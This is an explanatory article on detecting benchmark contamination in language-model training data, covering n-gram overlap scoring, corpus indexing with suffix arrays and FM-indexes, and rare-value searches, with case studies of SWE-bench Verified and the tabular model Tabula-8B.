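# Detecting benchmark contamination when the pretraining corpus cannot be fully searched

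## Benchmark contamination and why a complete search is often out of reach

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which developers and outside evaluators use to measure what an AI model can do. Benchmark contamination occurs when the model's training data includes those questions or material that gives away their answers. It makes a score hard to interpret, because a correct answer may come from skill at the task or from memory of that one question. Searching the training data for the questions is the obvious check, but the data can contain trillions of words, and for most models only the developer can see it.

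A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability since 2024. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty grading and contamination. Of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed, at least 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task over 15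 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the task text, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from a prompt containing little more than the task's identifier.

GPT-5 had the correct fixes while it questioned the models under test, so it might have revealed the answers to them. OpenAI therefore had another model check the strongest cases for such hints. The result is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 had leaked. The two faults also made each other worse, because when a test demands a detail that the task description omits, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage that programming skill cannot provide. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probes found fewer and milder leaks, but in a later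 audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

### How a leaked item raises a score

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model processes a very large body of text or tables called the pretraining corpus. Training adjusts the model's weights so that each next word becomes a little more probable given the words before it. A benchmark item is a test question, or a table row with a field left blank, together with the answer the model must give, called the label. If the corpus contains the question followed by its label, training makes that answer more probable after that question. Repeated copies strengthen the effect.

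Contamination inflates a benchmark score when a model does better on leaked items than on new ones. If the model answers a share *a* of new items and a share *b* of leaked items correctly, and a share *c* of the benchmark has leaked, its score is (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 60% of new items and 95% of leaked ones scores 67% on a benchmark of which a fifth has leaked. The extra seven points don't measure how well it will answer new questions. However, *b* does not have to exceed *a*. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz in which models stored leaked items without using them when answering.

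### Forms of contamination

The most direct form of contamination is a test item that appears with its label. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for very large text collections and used it to look for questions from 24 benchmarks. One match was a multiple-choice question about credit periods from MMLU, a widely used test of general and professional knowledge. The web page gave the question, the four options and then "Ans: A".

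A question can also leak without its answer. The same search found a school science question, on the right unit for distances between galaxies, with all its options intact but no answer. Such text cannot teach a model the answer directly, though Xu and colleagues think that even familiarity with the question could raise scores. They used a language model to sort the questions whose wording matched almost completely. In a web crawl from early 2025, 58% of these appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, another 6.2% with the answer in ordinary prose, and 30.2% with no answer. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered training corpus of 17 terabytes, 82.6% appeared with question and answer intact. Most of these matches were therefore the damaging kind, which includes the answer. These percentages cover only what a word-for-word search can find, and such a search largely misses the remaining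 forms of contamination.

Most overlap searches look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Rewording a benchmark item breaks these runs but leaves the problem the same. Braun cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which this kind of search missed paraphrased benchmark items that still inflated scores.

The least direct contamination comes from material that gives away the answer without containing any version of the item. For example, the tests for one SWE-bench Verified task, taken from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact, from Django's release notes, that the framework had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. A developer who deleted every copy of the benchmark from the corpus would still keep the release notes, and rightly,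 since they are ordinary documentation and a programming model should be able to use Django. The document a question writer used to create the item can also reveal the answer, as can later articles about the benchmark. With tables, even records on unrelated subjects can supply the answer.

The forms are ordered from direct to indirect, not by harm. A release note that names the missing parameter may help a model more than a copy of the task alone.

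### Who can search, and how much

A developer that holds the whole corpus is in the best position to deal with contamination, because it can compare every benchmark item with every document and delete matches before training. OpenAI urges developers to filter strictly by canary strings, which are unique codes that benchmark authors put in their files so that others can find and remove those files. This filtering catches only copies that still contain the code. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's account of what the search found.

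Sometimes the developer publishes the corpus, and anyone with enough computing power can search it. This is true of the main case discussed below, Tabula-8B, a language model for tables that Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt introduced in 2024 in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*. They took Llama 3-8B, a general language model from Meta, and trained it further on T4, a corpus of millions of tables filtered from the much larger TabLib collection. The model reads a table row as a string of short sentences ("The Attack is 120") and predicts the missing field. Gardner and colleagues reported that, given a few solved examples, it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than established methods for tabular data. One of the benchmarks they used was UniPredict, a set of tables from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and compete to model them. Gorla and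 Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-examined the model on 165 UniPredict datasets and searched T4 for the ones on which it did best. Eight of the top ten showed some form of contamination. Gorla and Puduppully chose Tabula-8B because Gardner and colleagues had released the corpus and the model, and the search would not have been possible otherwise.

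Gorla and Puduppully describe T4 as roughly 150 zip archives holding about 4 million tables and 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An exhaustive search, comparing every benchmark item with every part of the corpus, was "not tractable" for them. TabLib itself is far bigger, with 627 million tables (69 tebibytes) gathered from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (Eggert, Huo and colleagues, 2023, *TabLib*).

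Sources disagree even on the number of tables in T4. One abstract by Gardner and colleagues gives 1.5 million, and the dataset card, *T4 (The Tremendous TabLib Trawl)*, gives about 3.1 million. In *T4 Total Number of Tables*, fengyuli2002, a user of the hosting site, reported unpacking all 148 archives and counting 4,055,881 tables. The maintainers confirmed this count and said the preprint and the card were wrong. Another abstract of *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* gives 4.2 million, and nobody seems to have explained the small difference from the user's count.

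The best public estimate of the computing needed to search web text comes from Xu and colleagues. Their engine first builds an index, a compressed and searchable form of the text that takes up 44% of the original space. It can then count the occurrences of a phrase in seconds, however large the corpus. Building the index takes much longer. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one server with 128 virtual processors and two tebibytes of memory. For the whole of Common Crawl, about one petabyte (a thousand terabytes), they estimate 1,200 days on one such server, or 19 hours on 1,500 of them. Most university groups could not afford this, though a large company easily could.

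By that measure T4 is not especially large. Its dataset card lists 1.34 terabytes uncompressed, and Xu and colleagues indexed a text corpus of about that size in 1.3 node-days. But this kind of index does not suit tables. T4's files store data column by column, so someone would first have to write out each row as text. For tables, evaluators also mostly want to know whether several values occur together in one row, and the engine is slow at finding several strings in the same place. Gorla and Puduppully therefore probably lacked a suitable tool as much as they lacked computing power.

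In the third situation, an outside evaluator has no access to the corpus. Braun points out that most released models have no public corpus, which rules out overlap search. The evaluator can still search Common Crawl as a stand-in, since much training text comes from the web. A match shows that the developer could have collected the item, but not that the item passed the developer's filters. If there is no match, the item could still have come from a private or licensed source. Otherwise the evaluator has to test the model itself, as OpenAI did with Claude and Gemini.

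Tabula-8B falls under two of these headings. It was trained on T4, which is open, but it started from Llama 3-8B, whose pretraining corpus Meta has not released. Even a perfect search of T4 would not cover that earlier pretraining.

### Coverage and matching

A search can miss a leaked item because the evaluator never reads part of the corpus (incomplete coverage) or because the evaluator reads everything but looks for only one kind of resemblance (incomplete matching). Xu and colleagues covered the whole of each corpus they indexed, but their engine finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, a limit that more servers would not remove. They warn that small differences in the text may hide a leak. Gorla and Puduppully's search was incomplete in both ways, because they looked for chosen patterns, such as rare names and unusual combinations of values, and ran these searches only for datasets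 with high scores.

Recall is the share of leaked items in the corpus that a search finds. It depends on how much of the corpus the search covers and how well the matching rule recognises leaked items. Suppose 100 benchmark items have leaked. An evaluator searches a part of the corpus that contains 75 of them, and the matching rule recognises 80% of those, or 60 items. Recall is then 60% (0.75 × 0.80). Searching the rest of the corpus would raise recall to 80% if the rule worked equally well there, because it would still miss one leaked item in five. Improving the rule without searching more of the corpus could raise recall to at most 75%.

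This example gives the number of leaked items, but in a real search that number is unknown. An evaluator who finds 60 leaked items cannot tell from that number alone whether the corpus contains 60 or 600, and one who finds none cannot tell whether there were none to find or the search missed them.

Searches also produce false positives, which are matches that have nothing to do with the benchmark item. If the evaluator above flags 70 items and 10 of them are coincidences, the reported contamination rate is 7%. The true rate is 10% and the search found only 6%, so the false positives hide part of what it missed. Short questions are the usual cause. Xu and colleagues found the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, in the middle of an unrelated web page of sample dialogue. In the three corpora they analysed, false positives made up between 1% and 3.1% of the questions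 that had matched almost completely. A looser matching rule would catch more reworded items but also more coincidences, and somebody would have to read the matches to tell them apart.

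## Matching word sequences between benchmark and corpus

If a long run of words from a test question also occurs in a training document, the document probably contains the question or shares a source with it. Searching for these shared runs is the dominant method in practice because it is simple and works on very large corpora, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025). Developers can use it to clean a corpus before training, and evaluators can use it to set aside the benchmark items that match and score the model on the rest.

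### How an item gets its score

The evaluator first normalises both texts so that trivial differences, such as capitals and punctuation, do not prevent a match. *Python bindings for decon*, the documentation for one search program, gives the example of "Hello, World!" becoming "hello world". The evaluator then splits the benchmark item into overlapping word sequences of a fixed length, usually starting a new one at every word, and looks up each sequence in the corpus. The share of sequences found is the item's overlap score, and the item counts as contaminated if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

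OpenAI set the two best-known match lengths. For GPT-3 in 2020, it looked for shared runs of 13 words. For GPT-4 in 2023, it looked for shared strings of 50 characters, which is eight or nine English words. Both rules are still used. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares ways of selecting training text, follows the GPT-3 rule. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested how much reworded material the two rules catch.

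Xu and colleagues adopted the 50-character length for infini-gram mini, their search engine for web-scale text. They take every 50-character string that begins at the start of a word in the item and compute

*η* = (number of strings *s* in *S* with count(*s*) > 0) / |*S*|

where *S* is the set of strings from the item and count(*s*) is the number of times *s* occurs in the corpus. An item is "clean" if *η* is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. The cut-offs come from Meta's work on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues search only for the question (or, in reading tests, the passage), because an answer may be a single letter or number that occurs everywhere.

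An item of 100 English words is about 600 characters long, counting spaces, and yields about 90 strings of 50 characters. An exact copy in the corpus scores 100%. If the copy has three changed words, spaced well apart, each change breaks the nine or so strings that include that word, or about 27 in total. The score falls to 63/90, or 70%, and the item moves from dirty to suspicious, although any reader would recognise the same question. Nine well-spaced changes would break 81 strings and make the item clean. Because infini-gram mini needs exact matches, a changed capital letter or quotation mark counts as much as a new word.

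A small edit changes the score more when the question is short. A 12-word question yields only about four of these strings, all of which include the sixth word, so changing that word lowers the score from 100% to zero.

### Choosing the run length and the threshold

A stricter evaluator can flag an item if it shares even one 13-word run with the corpus. The 100-word item contains 88 such runs, and breaking them all would take at least seven changed words, evenly spread. The copy with three changes, which was merely suspicious before, would now be flagged.

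This rule also catches a lot of text that was not copied from a benchmark. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a large dataset of industrial source code, describes a training corpus from which the developers deleted every file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a solution from several programming benchmarks. The rule removed 907 of 404,720 files. Nearly all the matches came from ten benchmark tasks, and 380 of them came from one, a routine for splitting a list in PHP. Programmers tend to write such code in much the same way, and the developers concluded that most of the deleted files were not copies. Deleting them anyway was reasonable, since the rule removed only 0.22% of the corpus.

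Very short runs make the loss much larger. A rule based on runs of four characters, tried for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, removed 92–96% of the candidate rows and was later replaced. Four characters is shorter than the average English word, so almost any two texts share a run of that length.

One remedy is to give common phrases less weight. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the report on a small language model from the carmaker Xpeng, uses runs of only five words but weights them by rarity. Its contamination score is 0.75 times the overlap with the question plus 0.25 times the overlap with the answer. A training document counts as contaminated if the score is at least 0.8, or if the answer overlap alone is at least 0.5. A perfect copy of the question without any of the answer scores 0.75, just below the threshold, so the formula mainly detects questions that leaked with their answers.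 Yang and colleagues settle borderline cases with further rules and by hand, which may catch some of the question-only copies.

Another remedy is to add a second test, the longest common subsequence, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order, even when other words come between them. If three words in a 100-word passage are changed, the copy still shares 97 words with the original in the same order. The mid-training survey calls such combinations promising but not suitable for every kind of data.

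The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts the test item's runs or the training document's. The formula above takes the share of the *item's* runs that occur in the corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024), the paper on infini-gram mini's predecessor, instead describes a filter that deletes a training document if at least 80% of the *document's* 13-grams occur in the test data. That suits test data made up of whole documents, as the paper's was, but it would work poorly for quiz questions. A 100-word question on a 1,000-word web page accounts for only about a tenth of the page's runs, so the page would stay in the corpus. The description "13-gram decontamination with an 80% threshold" could therefore refer to either method.

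### Streaming the corpus past the benchmark

Comparing every benchmark item with every corpus document would take far too long. Programs instead build an index of the word sequences in either the benchmark or the corpus, then look up sequences from the other in it.

Indexing the benchmark takes fewer computing resources than indexing the corpus, because benchmarks are small. The program stores the runs from all the benchmark items in memory, then reads through the corpus once, checking each document. One open program of this kind is *decon*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, developed for Olmo 3, its family of language models with published training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes decon's two phases. In the detection phase, decon checks a run of tokens at regular intervals instead of at every position. When a run matches a benchmark, the second phase examines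 the surrounding text in full and calculates the score.

Skipping positions causes a program to miss few copied passages. If it checks a five-token run at every fifth position, any copied passage of nine tokens contains at least one run that it checks. In general, for runs of *n* tokens and a step of *s*, the program cannot miss an unbroken copy of *n* + *s* − 1 tokens or more. The Olmo team set the threshold after reading many matches and judging whether they were real.

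In the example in Ai2's documentation, decon searched 30 gigabytes of web text. It indexed the benchmarks in 39 seconds, read 5.16 million documents in 176 seconds and flagged 1,851 of them. One contained a physics question about a lens with a silvered face, among similar problems. The documentation's excerpt includes two of the answer options but not the correct one, so a high match score for the question did not establish that the answer had leaked too.

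At that speed, decon would need about 27 hours for the 17 terabytes of DCLM-baseline, and a little over two hours for a text corpus as large as T4. But decon is no better suited to tables than infini-gram mini. When a row is written out in sentences for Tabula-8B, it consists mostly of column names and connecting words, which it shares with every other row of the same table. Two rows with entirely different values could therefore have a high overlap score, and a copy of a row with its columns in another order could have a low score.

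*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open language models, applies the same design to a much larger corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which four of the models share. The team built an index of 8-token runs from 208 benchmarks, storing each run as a hash (a short number computed from the text), and removed documents that scored 0.85 or more. At most 0.026% of the documents matched, but the search does not find paraphrases.

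The main drawback of this approach is that the index covers only the benchmarks that existed when the developer built it. To check a new benchmark, somebody has to read the entire corpus again.

### Indexing the corpus

The alternative is to index the corpus once and then look up any benchmark, including those released later. The classic tool is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list.

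The list takes up a lot of space because it stores a long number for every position. The original infini-gram used such a list, and its index was about six times the size of the text. With earlier methods, storing an index for Internet-scale text would have cost around $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, a structure that Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini published in 2000 and that biologists often use to search DNA. It starts from the same sorted list but keeps, for each entry, only the character that comes just before that position. These characters compress well, and they are enough to count any phrase. The word "banana", with a dollar sign to mark its end, gives the following list:

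| Row | Text from this position | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $ | a |
| 1 | a$ | n |
| 2 | ana$ | n |
| 3 | anana$ | b |
| 4 | banana$ | $ |
| 5 | na$ | a |
| 6 | nana$ | a |

To count the string "nan", the program works backwards from its last letter. Rows 5 and 6 begin with "n", and both have an "a" before them, so "an" occurs twice. The program then finds the rows that begin with "an". In the sorted list, the first "a" in the right-hand column belongs to the first row that begins with "a", the second to the second, and so on. The letters in rows 5 and 6 are the second and third "a" in the column, so they lead to rows 2 and 3, the second and third rows that begin with "a". Only row 2 has an "n" before it, so "nan" occurs once.

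The general formula for this step is LF(*i*) = C(*c*) + rank(*c*, *i*). Here *c* is the character in the right-hand column of row *i*, C(*c*) is the number of characters in the text that sort before *c*, and rank(*c*, *i*) is the number of times *c* occurs in that column above row *i*. For row 5 this gives 1 + 1 = 2. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the size of the corpus, so the method remains fast on terabytes of text.

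To locate matches as well as count them, infini-gram mini stores every 32nd entry of the original list and works out the others by following the same links. This makes retrieving a document slower than counting a phrase. On the corpora that Xu and colleagues indexed, a count took under half a second for a phrase of up to ten characters and between 8 and 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters.

*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, a University of Washington dissertation on both search engines, puts the saving in space at a factor of 12 compared with the original infini-gram. In the latest version of their paper, Xu and colleagues increased the indexed text from 46 to 83 terabytes. Indexing took 99 days on one server, and the index fills about 37 terabytes.

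Indexing the corpus still takes longer for a single check. Indexing DCLM-baseline took 12.6 days on one server, while decon would need about a day at its published speed. A developer who only wants to clean a corpus before training has little reason to build an index. It is more useful to researchers who expect to search the same corpus many times or want to check future benchmarks against it.

### What developers remove

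Developers have not settled on one rule. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the guide to one of its data-preparation tools, still lists 13 as the default maximum run. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes a search with runs of eight that flags a benchmark item if more than half of its tokens match a passage of training text. The developers then ran a second search for passages with a similar meaning.

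*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on two of its language models, takes this approach further. For the data used after pretraining, NVIDIA compared every training sample with every question from 30 benchmarks. It used two simple, deliberately loose measures of similarity to find candidate matches, and a language model then judged each one. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing pretraining data, relies on decon alone. The developers checked about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks and removed 243.

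| Source | Text searched | Rule for removal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* | 630 million rows of web text | one shared run of 13 words | 0.13% |
| *CIDR* | 404,720 code files | one shared run of 13 tokens | 0.22% |
| *Infini-gram* | 931 million documents | 80% of the document's 13-grams | 0.08% |
| *K2-Horizon* | pretraining documents | 8-token runs, score of 0.85 | at most 0.026% |
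| *FLUX* | about 62 million documents | decon score above a set threshold | 0.0004% |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | post-training samples | similarity search, then a language model's verdict | 0.09% |

All these shares are small, but a small share of the corpus can match a large share of a benchmark. The 20,671 samples that NVIDIA removed were 0.09% of its post-training data, yet they matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, with matches in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. To judge how far to trust a score, an evaluator needs to know the share of benchmark questions that matched, but many developers publish only the share of training data that did.

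The shares are also hard to compare. In Ai2's example, decon flagged documents for matching MMLU nearly 30 times as often as it did in the FLUX corpus. The corpora may differ that much, or the two teams may have set different thresholds. Either way, FLUX's description of its data as "contamination-free" goes beyond the evidence, since the filter looked only for exact and nearly exact wording from nine benchmarks. The Lexical Imprint study has better support for its claim. It removed the overlapping rows, retrained the model from scratch, and found that the improvement under study survived. That rules out word-for-word copies as the explanation, but not reworded ones.

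### Copies that decontamination missed

Exact copies are the easiest contamination to find, but decontamination can still miss them. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that are solved by filling in a grid from a list of clues. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of these puzzles in the data Ai2 used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model is rewarded for solving problems correctly. The share was at least 70% for grids of four by four or larger.

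They found the exact copies of the puzzles while looking for reworded benchmark items, using a search that compares texts by meaning. They looked at only the ten most similar training examples for each puzzle, which is one reason the figure is a minimum.

Any of the matching rules above would have caught these copies if the team had applied it to the right data with ZebraLogic in the index. The *Olmo 3* report says the team focused its decontamination on midtraining, a stage between the main pretraining and fine-tuning, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of pretraining. The search probably missed the ZebraLogic copies because they were in the data for a later stage, which it didn't fully cover. If each of the roughly 495 puzzles occurred once, the copies made up about 0.3% of the 169,000 prompts in that dataset. That share would not stand out in the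 table above, even though half of the benchmark had leaked.

The effect on the score is less clear. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, and they found no copies in that stage's data. Training on other reasoning problems could also explain some of the later rise.

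The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that they could find it only because Ai2 publishes its data, and that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose developers publish nothing.

### Stand-ins for a closed corpus

An outsider who searches open web text in place of a closed corpus has to choose which text to search. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public bulletin, gives the percentage of dirty items for 24 benchmarks in several corpora. These are the figures for six of them, in two older training corpora and three successive releases of Common Crawl from 2025:

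| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
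| SWE-bench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The result can depend on which stand-in the evaluator searches. An evaluator would have found almost none of GSM8K in the first of the three crawls but three-quarters of it in the next. A single website that the crawler missed one month and reached the next could cause a jump like this. Developers usually combine many crawls, so the combined data might contain most of GSM8K unless the developer filtered it out.

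Results at or near zero also need careful interpretation. The older corpora contain none of the AIME 2024 problems because they end before the contest took place. The bulletin's figures for SWE-bench are close to zero in every corpus, yet OpenAI got three models to reproduce fixes or task details from SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that developers also train on code repositories, which a web crawl covers poorly. Another is that Xu and colleagues search for the text of the task, while much of what the models had memorised was the fix.

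Even a true match doesn't always mean that the benchmark leaked. Xu and colleagues traced matches back to their pages and found that some benchmark authors had taken their questions from the web. In other cases, a later quiz or dataset had reused the benchmark, a blog or paper had quoted an item as an example, or the same text had simply appeared in both places. The origin of a match hardly matters for judging a score, since the model could have learned the answer from any of these pages. It matters for prevention because keeping a test file private or marking it with a canary string doesn't affect pages that were online before the benchmark existed.

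The other common substitute for the pretraining corpus is a web search engine. The evaluator searches for a sentence from the item in quotation marks and reads the results. This requires no index or server, and it can find pages that are in none of the open corpora. But a search engine covers the current web, so some of its results went online after the model's training ended, and some pages that the developer collected have since disappeared. The evaluator also can't tell which pages the engine leaves out, and a second evaluator may get different results from the same search. Before counting a match, the evaluator should at least check that the page is older than the model's training data. Dated copies in web archives make this possible for some pages.

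## Searching for distinctive strings and combinations of values

Shared runs of words reveal little about whether a particular table row has leaked, but some of the values in a row are rare. An evaluator can pick a rare feature of the benchmark table, such as a name, an odd column heading or an unlikely set of figures, and search the corpus for that alone. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 in this way, and for seven of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B did best they found matching records that included the answers. (An eighth, on Peloton workouts, leaked without any matching record.)

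### From a pattern to a confirmed match

One of the seven datasets describes 753 married American women, and the model must predict whether each was in the labour force. Row 728 describes a woman of 41 with three children aged six or over, none younger, and $77,000 of family income that she did not earn herself. To find out whether T4 contains her record, the evaluator first chooses a pattern that occurs in the benchmark but rarely elsewhere. The column name for that income, `nwifeinc`, is a much better choice than her age, since the number 41 must occur in millions of rows.

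The evaluator then searches the corpus for the pattern. If the pattern appears thousands of times, it is too common and needs a second condition. If it appears a few times, the evaluator can read each document that contains it.

A hit shows only that the string occurs, so it is important to open the document. A table that contains `nwifeinc` might just list variables and their definitions, with no records of actual women. According to Gardner and colleagues, TabLib contains many tables of software documentation, and their filters for T4 may not have removed them all.

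If the document does contain records, the evaluator compares them with the benchmark field by field. This takes some judgement, because the copy may have different column names, units or rounding. Finally, the evaluator looks for the label. The matching record in T4 gives an age of 41, three older children, an income of 77.0 (in thousands of dollars) and the label "no", so it contains the benchmark's answer.

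### Names and other identifiers

Identifiers are the most convenient patterns to search for because a single string can lead to a specific benchmark item. Canary strings work the same way, but benchmark creators add them deliberately. Gorla and Puduppully searched for identifiers already in the data, such as Pokémon names, course IDs and stock ticker symbols.

Some of these are more precise than others. A course ID should identify one row, but a ticker symbol identifies a company, whose price table may have thousands of rows. The labour dataset also has a column of numbers that look like identifiers, but each is only the row's position in the file, so a value such as "728" could appear in any table with enough rows.

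In the Pokémon dataset, the model receives the name and battle statistics of a creature from the games and must choose its main type, such as Water or Dragon, from 18 options. Tabula-8B got 99.0% right. Most Pokémon names are invented words, so they are easy to search for, but a few, such as Golem, Persian and Ditto, have other meanings. To reduce false positives from such names, Gorla and Puduppully searched for only the 98 creatures that a comparison model had misclassified. That model, which they call Alpaca, is a version of Llama 3-8B that they trained on general instructions without any tables. They found all 98 creatures in T4 with the correct type.

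This is good evidence that T4 gives away the answers for those 98 creatures. But choosing the items that Alpaca got wrong does not exclude names with other meanings. Requiring a second value in the same row, such as Sharpedo's attack score of 120, would have been safer.

The choice also left the check without a control group. Gorla and Puduppully suggest that Tabula-8B may have done better than Alpaca on these items because it had memorised them from T4. To support that, they would need to show that T4 is less likely to contain the items Alpaca got right, but it probably contains nearly all of those too. If 5% of the Pokémon were missing from T4, a random sample of 98 would include at least one missing name more than 99% of the time. The 98 were not a random sample, but fans who publish lists of Pokémon have no reason to favour the ones a language model gets wrong.

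The other models' scores also suggest that Llama 3 had learned most of the Pokémon types before it was trained on T4. Llama 3-8B got 67.7% right without further training, and Alpaca got 88.2%. Gorla and Puduppully trained another version of Alpaca, adding 10,000 examples from 20 other datasets in which the model had to choose between ranges of numbers. None of those datasets was about Pokémon, yet this version scored 96.8%, closing about four-fifths of the gap between Alpaca and Tabula-8B.

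### Column names

One match on a distinctive column name locates a whole table. Searching for these names also takes little compute, because T4's file format stores column names separately from the data, so a program can read them without loading the rows. But many tables have no distinctive column names. For example, almost any table of daily share prices has columns called Date, Open, High, Low and Close.

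In 2024, Gardner and colleagues checked their own benchmarks for contamination by comparing column names. They found that at most a third of the benchmark tables might occur in T4, and expected this figure to include false positives, especially for tables with generic column names. But comparing names can also miss a table if someone renamed its columns before republishing it, so a third is not a firm upper limit.

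The labour data have gone through several such changes. They come from a long-running American household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. The economist Thomas Mroz analysed them in a 1987 paper, and textbook authors have used them as an example since then. Several add-on packages for the statistics program R include a copy. carData's *U.S. Women's Labor-Force Participation* describes one with eight columns, Ecdat's *Mroz* one with 18, and Rchoice's *Labor Force Participation* one with nine. Each has 753 rows, but the names and codes differ:

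| Copy | Children up to 5 | Children 6 to 18 | Age | Income apart from the wife's | Label for a woman in the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPredict | kids5 | kids618 | age | nwifeinc | lfp = 1 |
| T4 | k5 | k618 | age | inc | lfp = yes |
| carData | k5 | k618 | age | inc | lfp = yes |
| Rchoice | k5 | k618 | age | inc | lfp = 1 |
| Ecdat | child6 | child618 | agew | no such column | work = no |

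The table in T4 agrees with carData's version in every column shown here, so it is probably a copy of that file. The label in Ecdat's version would mislead a careless evaluator because it records whether the woman worked *at home*, so "no" means that she was in the labour force. A program that expected "yes" for these women would find the wrong label in every row, although the information is the same. Differences like these also prevent row hashes, which developers often use to find duplicate rows, from matching.

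It is not clear how Gorla and Puduppully found the T4 table. Their appendix says they searched for the column names `kids5`, `hushrs` (the husband's working hours) and `nwifeinc`. The T4 table has `k5` and `inc` instead of `kids5` and `nwifeinc`, and if it is a copy of carData's version, it has no column for the husband's hours. A search for exactly those three names would not have found it.

The most likely explanation is the label column, `lfp`, which the paper's main text lists among the distinctive names and which both tables share. Gorla and Puduppully may also have searched for values. The paper does not explain this step, though the code released with it might. The match holds either way, because they then compared the values. But another evaluator who followed the appendix exactly could find no matches for a dataset whose 753 records are all in T4.

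### Combinations of values

If a table has neither names nor unusual headings, the evaluator can search for several values that occur together in one row. Each value may be common on its own. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many rows would contain all of them by coincidence. The expected number is

*E* = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where *N* is the number of rows in the corpus, *k* is the number of fields in the search, and each *p* is the share of rows that have the right value in one of those fields.

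Suppose a corpus has 2 billion rows, close to T4's 2.1 billion. Suppose also, with invented frequencies, that one row in 30 has the right age, one in 20 the right number of children and one in 500 the right income. The expected number of chance matches is 2,000,000,000 × 1/30 × 1/20 × 1/500, or about 6,700. Finding one row with all three values is therefore almost no evidence of contamination, since thousands of unrelated people would match.

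Adding fields quickly reduces the expected number of chance matches. Two more fields, each matching in one row in 1,000, lower it to about 0.007. A match on all five fields would be convincing if the evaluator searched for only one benchmark row. But an evaluator who repeats the search for each of 753 rows should expect about five chance matches in total, so one or two matches would not be proof of a leak.

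The formula assumes that the fields are independent, but values in the same row are often related. Husbands and wives, for example, tend to be of similar age. Suppose that the husband is 48 in one row in 30 overall, but in one in ten of the rows where the wife is 41. Multiplying by 1/30 instead of 1/10 would then give a third of the true number of chance matches. The correct multiplier for each new field is the frequency of its value among the rows that already match on the earlier fields. If two columns always contain the same number, that frequency is 1, so a match on the second adds no evidence.

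The frequencies should also describe the corpus, not the benchmark. The women in the labour dataset were between 30 and 60, so perhaps one in 30 of them was 41. Most rows in T4 have no column for a person's age, so a match on age is much rarer there. But a program that ignores column names and accepts the number 41 anywhere in a row will find far more matches.

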